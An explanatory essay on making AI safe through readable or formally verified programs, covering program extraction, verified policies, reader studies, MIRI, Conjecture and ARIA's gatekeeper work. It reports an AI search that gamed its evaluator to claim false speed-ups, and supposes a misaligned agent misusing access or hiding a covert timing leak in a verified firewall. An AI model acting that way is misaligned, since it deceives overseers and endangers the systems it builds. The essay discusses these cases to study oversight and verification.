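Designers can also push a neural network toward readable structure while it trains, for example by penalizing connections so that most of them disappear. *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, a forum post, argues that light pressure leaves the network about as messy as before, while strong pressure severely impairs it. The post estimates that a useful degree of sparsity makes training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient, and argues that searching for symbolic programs is even less practical.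 If this estimate is right and compute continues to get a hundred times cheaper per decade, a readable network would lag 10 to 15 years behind an opaque one trained on the same budget. The post allows that someone might find a balance that makes a system usefully clearer without severely impairing it.

### Networks turned into Python

Experiments on very small tasks suggest that some of the difficulty does come from the medium. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a tool called MIPS that turns trained networks into Python programs. It works in four steps:

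1. It trains the smallest network it can find that performs a task perfectly. The network reads a list one item at a time and carries a few numbers forward as its memory.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler but equivalent form.
3. It checks whether the states of the memory fall into clusters that stand for bits or whole numbers.
4. It searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce how the network updates its memory and computes its output.

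The researchers tested MIPS on 62 tasks that their networks had learned to perform perfectly, and it produced a correct program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote Python from examples and had three tries, solved 30 but missed 13 that MIPS solved. MIPS often failed when a task became slightly harder. It extracted a program for adding numbers in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and one for the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four. It also failed when a network's memory was noisy or held continuous quantities, which is a bad sign for using it on larger networks.

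One task was to add up the last five numbers in a list. Michaud and colleagues print two programs that MIPS extracted for this task, one with the simplification in step 2 and one without. Each program carries five variables from one item to the next, and `x` is the new item.

| Quantity | With simplification | Without simplification |
|---|---|---|
| New `a` | `x` | `-b + c + 190` |
| New `b` | `a` | `b - c - d - e + x + 480` |
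| New `c` | `b` | `b - e + 8` |
| New `d` | `c` | `-b + e - x + 472` |
| New `e` | `d` | `a + b - e - 187` |
| Output, from the new values | `a + b + c + d + e` | `-d + 483` |

The simplified program remembers the last five items and adds them. The other program gives the same answers, but a reader has to work through the algebra for six items to see that the oldest one cancels out. Both are short, correct Python programs, so explicit code isn't always readable. Since both perform the same easy task, the complexity of the world can't explain why the second is harder to read. The network had stored its numbers in an arbitrary way, and MIPS undid this by changing coordinates. Nobody knows how much of the difficulty of understanding a large model comes from arbitrary choices like this.

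MIPS also extracted a program that adds binary numbers by the standard method, digit by digit with carrying. The researchers used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, to show that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including those outside the test set. They set up this proof manually and hope that later versions will automate it.

### Decision trees that a solver can check

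*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) is more about checking programs than reading them. Its method, VIPER, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network that controls an agent. The training concentrates on situations where a wrong move would do the most harm, which keeps the trees about a tenth the size of those from an earlier method.

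| Task | Nodes in the tree | Score of tree and network | What the researchers verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 and 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten time steps |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 and 250 | The repaired tree never loses |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 and 21 | How far the inputs can shift, at five positions, before the move changes |
| Make a simulated animal run | 9,757 | 4,014 and 4,189 | Nothing reported |

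The tree for simplified Pong had played perfectly in tests, but an automatic solver found a game the tree could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and might miss it. The researchers located the bad decision and added a rule at the top of the tree to override it. The solver then proved, in less than five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses. The original network didn't have this fault, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether it had others. The repair of the tree is a small but complete example of what Russell hopes for, because the researchers could find the exact fault, fix it locally and prove that the fix worked.

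The proofs depend on a description of the environment. The researchers had none for Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the tree wins. For the pole, they used a linear approximation of the physics. They also found that a perfect score can hide a fault. A tree and a network that never let the pole fall were both unstable, meaning they did not settle with the pole upright. To get a provably stable tree, they had to train it on a different teacher.

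A person can read a tree with 3 nodes and, with patience, one with 31. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always list the rules that led a deep VIPER tree to an action, but that people can't carry out the computations themselves. Checking remains practical on larger trees than reading does. Each robustness calculation on a 769-node tree took less than three seconds, while a tool for verifying neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same positions and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

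### A program for driving

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) used a trained network to guide a search for programs that drive a simulated race car. The car has 29 sensors, but the acceleration program shown in the paper uses only two. The program sets a target engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale when the car is almost exactly on the center line, and 0.40 otherwise. It approaches the target using a standard control engineering formula with three fitted constants, 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79.

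Verma and colleagues gave the search a template that required programs to switch between formulas of this kind. Without the template, the search did not find a program that could finish the race on either training track within 12 hours. With it, the program took 1:02 per lap on the easier track and 2:39 on the harder one, compared with 0:54 and 1:50 for the network. They proved that the program's acceleration command changes only slightly when engine speed is steady. They also proved limits on the commands, but these were far wider than the range the simulator allows.

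The program's greatest success was on four tracks it had not trained on. It finished all of them, and the network crashed on every one. Verma and colleagues credited the restrictions in the template. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* that the program did well simply because it drove slowly, so they trained networks with a reward that put less weight on speed. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to finish the easier training track, but 76% and 69% of those also finished its two unfamiliar tracks. On the harder training track, only 4 of 15 networks learned to finish, and all four also finished its two unfamiliar tracks.

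Researchers had been able to read the driving program for seven years, but they still needed an experiment to test why it did well on new tracks. A reader can use the code to calculate the acceleration command for any sensor values, but predicting what the car will do on an unfamiliar bend also requires knowledge of the car and the track, which the code doesn't contain.

### Studies of readers

Verma and colleagues call their programs "compact and human-readable by construction" and say that experiments can't easily demonstrate interpretability. Eight years later, *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) makes a similar claim for programs that schedule jobs, and leaves studies with human subjects to future work. One of its rules gives priority to the job with the most work remaining if

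`1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0`

According to the paper, AO is high when operations are available and ST is high when their durations vary a lot. A reader can therefore see from the signs which way each quantity pushes the decision, but needs five measurements and some arithmetic to predict it. The paper uses a language model as an optional explainer and suggests checking that the explanation mentions only concepts in the program and gets the sign of each coefficient right.

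*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses measurable proxies to estimate how easily a person could work through a program, which avoids the expense of human studies. It reports that these proxies lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies. More interpretable programs sometimes performed better than less interpretable ones, but no one type of program gave the best trade-off between interpretability and performance on every task.

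Experiments with people have been less encouraging. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported a series in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a formula with two features were better at predicting the model's estimates, so the formula was understandable in the usual sense. But people who saw the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large errors, such as its estimate for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers thought the extra information had probably overloaded them.

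In 2023, Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested whether people can check a specification. They asked 62 participants, some of whom knew formal methods, to judge whether a set of requirements would keep a simulated robot safe and let it win a game of capture the flag. The requirements used signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that unfold over time, such as reaching the flag within 20 steps while staying away from an opponent. Participants saw them as formulas, in English or as decision trees. On average they judged 45% of the specifications correctly, and they tended to approve them whether or not they were valid. Those who knew formal methods were especially likely to be overconfident.

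Neither experiment used programs found by search, and the participants had far less time than engineers who maintain a system for years. But the apartment model and the capture-the-flag requirements were much simpler than anything that would control a powerful AI. The results are evidence against assuming that people will catch errors just because they can see the code.

### Programs from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

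DeepMind's program-search systems provide better evidence that people can learn from what a search finds. One of them, FunSearch, rewrites only one function, so there is little code to read. While studying a function it found for a problem related to cap sets, the researchers noticed that the function treated certain groups of coordinates interchangeably, a symmetry they hadn't known about. They then restricted the search to solutions with this symmetry and found better ones.

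AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centers. The rule is a few lines long and scores each machine by how much of its free processor capacity and memory the job would use. DeepMind reported that the rule outperformed a neural approach and that engineers preferred it because they could understand and debug it, so Google didn't have to choose between performance and readability.

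To find a method for multiplying matrices, AlphaEvolve evolved a numerical optimizer with many finely adjusted settings. The optimizer's result is a long list of coefficients. Few people would understand matrix multiplication better after reading the list, but a computer can confirm by exact algebra that the coefficients work.

Both systems use language models trained on human code, so they tend to write code in a human style, with meaningful names and familiar steps. Much of the readability probably comes from that training, since a program does not need to be readable to score well. If developers train future models mainly by rewarding programs that score well, the models may lose these habits. Developers could also reward clarity, but they would need a way to evaluate it, and the studies of readers suggest that a program that looks clear may not help anyone find mistakes.

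### Proof without reading

A proof checker can confirm that a proof about a program is valid without anyone reading the program or the proof. Finding the proof may take an enormous amount of computation, and the proof may have millions of steps, but the checker can be small enough for people to examine thoroughly.

George Necula and Peter Lee applied this idea to untrusted code in 1996. They gave an operating system small programs, written in hand-tuned machine-level code, for filtering network traffic. Each program came with a proof that it would follow the system's safety rules, such as limits on which memory it could access. The operating system checked the proof in one to three milliseconds and then ran the program at full speed. The check didn't depend on who had written the program, so the method would work equally well for programs found by search.

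Some programs are easy to read but hard to prove anything about. One such program starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until the result is 1. Computers have confirmed that it stops for every starting number up to 2⁷¹, but nobody has proved that it always does. The unsimplified program for adding five numbers, by contrast, is hard to read but easy to verify with algebra.

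A developer who needs proofs has to limit the search to programs that provers can handle. The choice of programming language can help with this. For example, if the language doesn't allow unlimited loops, every program written in it will eventually stop. People have to impose this restriction, but it rules out few useful programs, because a useful program has to finish within some time limit anyway. Other properties may need a separate proof for each program, in which case the search has to find proofs as well as programs.

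### A proved program that does the wrong thing

Suppose a hospital wants a program that puts waiting patients in order of urgency, and specifies that nobody in the output may be less urgent than the next person:

`for every i: urgency(output[i]) ≥ urgency(output[i+1])`

A search that tries short programs first will soon find this one:

`return []`

The program returns an empty list for every input. Proving that it follows the rule is trivial, because an empty list has no neighboring pairs that could break the rule. A proof checker would correctly accept the proof.

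The hospital notices at once and adds that every patient in the input must appear in the output. A program that lists somebody twice still passes. The hospital then requires each patient to appear exactly as often as in the input, so only programs that sort the list can pass. But the specification still allows any order among equally urgent patients. A verified program may put the most recent arrival first. If equally urgent patients keep arriving, the person who has waited longest may never see a doctor.

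The last error, putting newer patients first when urgency is equal, is the most dangerous because the program appears to work, and tests with patients of different urgency would never reveal it. Someone who read the code and noticed this ordering might well ask why it was there. Reading code can reveal a requirement that nobody thought to write down, which a proof can't do. If people stop reading programs because they have proofs, they lose one of their main ways of finding mistakes in the specification.

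Experts make similar mistakes with verified software. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems that other researchers had formally verified, and found 16 bugs. The bugs arose where the verified code relied on false assumptions, mostly about the unverified software around it.

### A search that exploited its evaluator

In practice, a strong search can exploit a weak evaluator. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics chips. Its evaluator compared each program's output with that of a trusted version and timed the program. Sakana reported that many calculations ran 10 to 100 times faster.

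Outside users soon found that one program with a reported 150-fold speed-up was about three times slower than the original. The evaluator had left the trusted version's answer in the chip's memory. The new program's output area reused that memory, so the evaluator read the right answer there even though the program had not calculated it. Sakana acknowledged that the search had exploited faults in the evaluation code, and said it would correct the evaluator and revise its results.

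The outsiders could diagnose the fault because the programs were explicit and Sakana had published them. But it had published thousands that passed the evaluator, far more than a team could read carefully. A proof that the output is correct for every input would have excluded this trick, provided that someone had realized that leftover memory mattered and included it in the formal description of the chip.

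### What survives when search replaces human design

A program found by search runs exactly as written, so an engineer can usually replay a failure, trace it to a particular operation and test a repair, as Bastani and colleagues did with the Pong tree. Engineers may also be able to prove properties of the program, if the language suits the prover and the search can find proofs. Debugging and proof are possible because the program is explicit, whether a person or a search designed it.

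Programs found by search are less certain to be modular. In the unsimplified program for adding five numbers, almost every variable depends on several others, so changing one formula would ruin the result. Library learning encourages reusable parts, but a part can be reusable without having a clear meaning. Developers who need strictly separate components, such as one for goals, have to build them in and accept any loss of performance.

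Programs usually become harder to read as they grow, and if a search found them, the purpose of each part may never be known. A human programmer can explain what a line of code is for, but a search keeps a line because programs containing it scored well. They may have scored well because of a real insight, a coincidence or a fault in the evaluator.

The first premise therefore holds more firmly for checking programs than for reading them. Readability matters little when the task has a complete specification, as binary addition does. For an agent that acts in the open world, people would need to read the program to discover what they had failed to specify, but such a program is also likely to be too large to read.

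## Safety programmes that bet on explicit structure

The objection's fourth premise is that developers will not build their most capable systems with an approach that other methods have overtaken, however safe it is. Since 2017 several groups have tried to make AI safe through transparent or formally specified designs. Their record is the closest thing to a test of that premise, but not a very good one, because developers can't turn down a safe but weaker system until somebody has built it, and most of these projects ended or changed course before they had.

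### MIRI's search for new foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, is one of the oldest organizations working on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2017 it began looking for a way to build AI without relying on gradient descent. MIRI (2020) says it aimed to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and to understand the parts of thinking that can be "very transparent". Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that he had hoped for practical foundations for "alignable" AI, meaning AI to which people could reliably give the right goals.

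Outsiders know little else about the design, because MIRI kept most of this work private by default and warned that the work it did publish was unrepresentative. The project clearly shared Russell's goal of a system that people could understand, but the system may not have been program-based in the sense of keeping all its knowledge in explicit code.

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He left open whether MIRI had carried out the research badly, the problem was inherently very hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. He and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to different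 experiments.

The project was also small. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 on all its activities, including relocating staff during the pandemic. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before.

Soares said that slow progress was part of the reason for stopping. In his view, research on making AI safe has to be done before the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, and a team moving too slowly to meet that deadline should switch to work that might meet it.

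This differs somewhat from the failure Sutton describes, because MIRI never reported any early success. The bitter lesson could still have contributed, since the rapid progress of large neural networks may have made the deadline seem closer. But a project can miss a deadline even if its method could have kept improving indefinitely. MIRI's leaders also remained pessimistic about most other safety proposals, so their change of course was not an endorsement of trained networks.

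### Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy co-founded in 2022, had a more modest goal. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". A system is boundable if engineers can say in advance what it will not be able to do. That might be possible even if nobody knows how to give the system good goals, which Conjecture believed was a far harder problem.

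Conjecture meant to bound the system by making it reason as people do, in steps that people can inspect, and by keeping its abilities within the human range. It argued that society already has a lot of experience building safe and useful institutions out of reasoners of roughly human ability. It contrasted its plan with "Magical" end-to-end systems, whose abilities emerge from training without anyone understanding how they work. Conjecture said it would share few technical details for now, because most other developers were racing to build the most powerful and general AI possible.

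Many of the commenters on *Cognitive Emulation* on the forum LessWrong doubted that such a system could compete. One thought that a project to build general AI from scratch should have started seven years earlier. Another said the plan resembled attempts at AI from before deep learning, which had not worked. This commenter also expected the first system that could help much with safety research to be opaque, and dangerous systems to follow soon after, before a slower method could catch up. That argument roughly combines the objection's second and fourth premises.

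A more optimistic reader compared the project to the sequencing of the human genome, where a competitor using a different technology started about seven years late and finished at about the same time. But the genome was a fixed target, whereas general AI models keep improving while a rival tries to catch up. The competitor also relied more heavily on computers to assemble the sequence, so the example supports Sutton's argument at least as well as it supports the optimistic one.

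Another reader questioned the safety claim, pointing out that splitting a system into components doesn't automatically make it easier to interpret, so a developer has to show that each design is. Someone else asked how the approach would gain users if it was not competitive, and whether the plan was for lawmakers to ban end-to-end systems. A ban would defeat the fourth premise, but the outcome would then depend more on politics than on the merits of the design.

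Conjecture's later *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* gives a more concrete description. It recommends building AI "by component, using LLMs sparingly", with each language model trained for a specific, predictable task. Customers would first automate ordinary office workflows, then harder ones. The design places neural networks within an explicit structure. An engineer could see which component received which task, but assurance of safety would still depend on each network behaving predictably.

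In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was becoming US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence. Companies close for many reasons, so the closure is weak evidence about the design Conjecture pursued. But Leahy's move suggests that he now has more hope of persuading governments than of offering developers a safer product.

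### Russell's results so far

Russell's project aims at general-purpose AI that can use knowledge in ways its training examples don't cover. Schmidt Sciences illustrates this with the observatory that detects gravitational waves by comparing laser beams. Its inventors needed to know physics, but they didn't learn to design it from billions of similar observatories.

Schmidt Sciences lists five papers from 2023 and 2024 as results. The one closest to the plan presents SMCP3, a method that improves the inference that probabilistic programs depend on. It lets users write additional probabilistic programs that propose possible explanations of the data. Another paper describes a form of guided program search in which a neural network repeatedly edits a draft program. The network learns by undoing random changes to correct programs, much as image generators learn to remove noise from pictures.

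The other three papers are further from the goal of readable AI. One examines how much agents need to know about each other to coordinate well, and another tries to explain when reinforcement learning with deep networks succeeds. The last reports evidence that a chess network looks ahead to future moves, although nobody programmed it to. That paper helps us understand end-to-end networks, the systems Russell wants an alternative to.

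This is a reasonable output for a small academic project, but none of the five papers presents a general-purpose agent or a proof that one is safe. They therefore don't test the fourth premise either. They provide possible parts of Russell's system but don't yet show how powerful the whole system would be.

### A gatekeeper around an opaque system

It may not be necessary to make the most capable part of a system readable. Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, describe a family of designs with three components:

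- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects the outside world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof, which other people can audit, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is correct.

A gatekeeper uses these components to decide what an AI system may do. Suppose that a neural network controls the pump for a water tank, and that the water level must always stay between 2 and 8 meters. The world model has one equation for how the level changes each minute:

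`next level = level + pump − demand`

The pump can add between 0 and 1 meter of water per minute. Customers can use anything from 0 to 1 meter, and the model doesn't say how likely each amount is. The engineers also write a simple backup rule, which runs the pump at full power if the level is below 5 meters and turns it off otherwise. They can prove in two steps that the backup rule is safe:

1. From any level between 2 and 5 meters, the pump adds 1 meter and customers use at most 1 meter, so the level can't fall. It can rise by at most 1 meter, to 6.
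2. From any level between 5 and 8 meters, the pump is off, so the level can't rise. It can fall by at most 1 meter, to 4.

The level therefore stays between 2 and 8 meters indefinitely. The gatekeeper allows any action the network proposes, as long as every possible demand would leave the level in that range. If the level is 2.5 meters and the network proposes adding 0.2, the level could drop to 1.7, so the gatekeeper blocks this and uses the backup rule instead. The level will then be between 2.5 and 3.5.

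As with the controllers that Chaudhuri describes, the proof does not depend on how the network works, so developers could replace the network with one a thousand times larger without changing the gatekeeper. This helps explain how Skalse and colleagues can argue that guaranteed systems could remain competitive with ordinary ones. It also offers a way around the dilemma between readability and scale, because the network does the difficult work and can grow with compute, while the explicit part only has to recognize unsafe actions.

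To keep this guarantee, the gatekeeper must sometimes block good actions. The network may have learned that customers use almost no water at three in the morning, in which case adding 0.2 meters would have been harmless and saved electricity. The gatekeeper blocks it anyway because its world model allows for higher demand. A more detailed model would block fewer good actions, but someone would have to build and justify it.

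The guarantee also fails if the world model is wrong. If a burst pipe drains 2 meters in a minute, the level can fall from 2.5 meters to 1.5 even with the pump at full power, although neither the proof nor the program contains an error. One equation is enough to model a tank, and engineers can install a sensor to detect leaks. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI agent's emails might affect a company, let alone a country.

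Skalse and colleagues nonetheless think testing is inadequate for the most dangerous systems. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They also argue that above some level of capability or risk, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe.

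### ARIA's plan and its redirection

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, tried to put this framework into practice. Its project is "backed by £59m", according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The project began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its first director was David Dalrymple, another co-author of the 2024 paper.

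Under the original plan, some teams would build tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. A single nonprofit would receive £18 million to develop machine learning that could use those tools. Other teams would then apply the resulting gatekeeper to problems such as running energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA also wanted to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers whose guarantees others could verify.

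In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part while it was choosing the nonprofit. It had already offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought many of the capabilities ARIA had planned to fund would soon appear anyway. He also thought ARIA would probably not select any of the teams, and he agreed when a colleague suggested stopping at once.

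ARIA cancelled the specialized machine learning and moved the £18 million to the explicit tools, so the decision was not simply a victory for the bitter lesson over explicit structure. General models had made a narrower learning project look unnecessary, which fits Sutton's preference for general methods. They had also made tools for specifying and proving things look more valuable, because there would soon be much more AI-generated work to check. Both judgments were forecasts, and since no team received the main grant, nobody knows how a model trained specially for the task would have compared with a general one.

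ARIA then narrowed the applications as well, making cybersecurity the main focus. It dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems but let those already under way finish. Dalrymple said he preferred information technology because research there produces results sooner and society might have less time to prepare for advanced AI than he had thought. He suggested starting with a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose equipment increasingly communicates over the internet.

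On the project's webpage, ARIA gives another reason, which bears directly on the fourth premise. ARIA had wanted to show that deploying AI through a gatekeeper was much less risky than offering everyone a general-purpose chat system. A gatekeeper offers little protection against a model that people can also use without one, and the plan assumed that AI that was dangerous in the wrong hands might not become openly available. ARIA says recent progress has falsified that hypothesis.

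Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, reaches a similar conclusion in *Safeguarded AI*, her revised statement of the project's aims from May 2026. She considers a timely international consensus on gatekeepers "less likely" than before. The project now aims to make society more resilient, mostly by making formal verification much faster and cheaper.

### Proofs at the speed of AI

Verification has been too slow to keep up with the code that AI can write. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. By comparison, researchers spent about 20 person-years proving that seL4, an operating system kernel of only about 8,700 lines, was correct.

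In a DARPA project, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a piloted helicopter. Ammann is betting that large numbers of AI agents could do most of the work of building such components and proving them correct.

The agents would need different tools from those human mathematicians use. ARIA is funding a database in which storing a theorem and checking its proof are the same operation, so any theorem in it must be true if the checker and its axioms are sound. Many agents could explore different proofs at once and keep a record of their failed attempts. ARIA also wants a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks, because no existing language covers them all.

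Some systems, such as a power grid controlled by a neural network, may be too complicated for an ordinary proof. Ammann proposes learned certificates for these. The traditional certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that keeps falling until the system settles into a stable state. Finding one by hand may be hopeless for a large system, but a neural network can be trained to represent one. Checking that the function always falls is much easier than finding it, so nobody has to trust the network that represents it.

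Since September 2026, ARIA has been inviting teams to build security software that is ready for real use and has machine-checked proofs of its most important properties. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner will try to break what they produce. These attacks should test the software better than proofs alone, because they can reveal false assumptions about the hardware or the attacker. The first funding decisions are due on November 30, so it is too early to say how large a system the method can handle.

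### Bitter lesson, small budgets or too little time

These projects are not four separate confirmations of the bitter lesson. None reported a system that outperformed its rivals and then fell behind, and none compared an explicit design and a trained network with the same budget on the same task.

Small budgets could explain much of these programmes' record. Even ARIA's £59 million, spread over more than three years and many teams, is small compared with what the largest AI companies spend. But funders' reluctance to spend more is partly a response to that record. Neural networks attracted enormous investment partly because each increase in spending produced a visibly better system. MIRI could not show investors similar gains, and it is hard to say whether a hundred times as much money would have produced them.

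Secrecy makes the two earlier failures especially hard to interpret. Outside researchers could not check MIRI's unpublished theory for mistakes or try its methods with more compute. Doing so might have helped them decide among Soares's three explanations. Conjecture also withheld details, with a similar effect. ARIA is making its tools open source by default, so other researchers should be able to learn more from its successes and failures.

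Lack of time is the explanation with the most direct support from the people involved. Soares and Dalrymple both changed course partly because they thought advanced AI might arrive before their original plans could succeed. This is a practical problem for program-based AI even if its methods have no inherent limit, since a design that would be competitive in 2045 can't make the systems that developers deploy in 2030 safer. The case against these projects therefore depends on how fast general models continue to improve, and a long slowdown would make some of the abandoned work worth revisiting.

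ARIA's experience is the best evidence for the fourth premise, because its leaders explicitly considered adoption. They had hoped that developers would accept a restriction in exchange for guarantees, but came to doubt that enough would in time. But this was one funder's political judgment, and a serious accident or a new law could change it. Developers may also adopt verification voluntarily where it helps them. Dalrymple expects AI companies to want ARIA's tools for training, since a proof is much harder to fake than a passing score on a set of tests.

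If he is right, the companies will use explicit methods to make their neural networks more capable. He calls this a win for both sides, because the improved models will be better at producing verified software. But a model that reasons more rigorously may also be better at finding weaknesses in other people's systems. The overall effect on safety depends on whether defenders can install verified software faster than attackers can exploit the same models.

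### The network that writes the programs

Under ARIA's new plan, general models search for programs and proofs, while explicit specifications and a small proof checker provide the assurance. This fits the bitter lesson well, because the search can improve with compute and the checker doesn't have to. The plan keeps the part of Russell's safety case that concerns finished programs, but gives up, at least for now, his larger aim of knowing the goals and future behaviour of the most capable system itself.

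A proof that a firewall is correct does not show how the AI agent behaved while writing the firewall. The agent may have had access to the company's files, passwords and network, and could have misused them before delivering a correct program. Developers can run the agent in an isolated environment and limit its permissions. Those precautions could use verified software too, but someone has to set them up for each task, and they work only if they cover every way the agent could act.

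The specification may also leave something out, as the hospital's rules for sorting patients did. Suppose engineers require a proof that a firewall blocks every forbidden message. An agent could write a firewall that meets this requirement but delays permitted messages by tiny amounts, in a pattern that reveals a secret to anyone watching the traffic. Programmers sometimes leave such leaks by accident, but a capable and badly aligned model could look for them on purpose.

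The difficulty is greatest when AI also helps write the specification. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. ARIA is therefore funding tools that would help people express what they want, show them unusual cases and point out hidden assumptions. AI would be useful for all of these tasks, but if the model that drafts a specification also chooses which unusual cases to show, a person may approve a requirement without seeing the case that would have revealed its weakness. Using a different model to review the specification would help, although two models with similar training may overlook the same things.

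Ammann lists this dependence among the project's open questions. The plan is designed to avoid blind trust in the agents, but how much useful work they can do still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. ARIA is also watching whether alignment methods keep working as models improve, and whether it can assume that people will still be able to steer the models through 2030. Verification therefore reduces the need for alignment research on neural networks but does not eliminate it.

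Most of what general models do never passes through a proof checker. A model that writes a verified firewall may also advise a minister, negotiate a contract or design its own successor. ARIA's original plan would have put a gatekeeper between powerful AI and many of its uses. The revised plan protects particular pieces of infrastructure, which would limit the damage that a hostile person or a misbehaving AI could do to them. That would improve safety, but it would not make the neural network any easier to understand.
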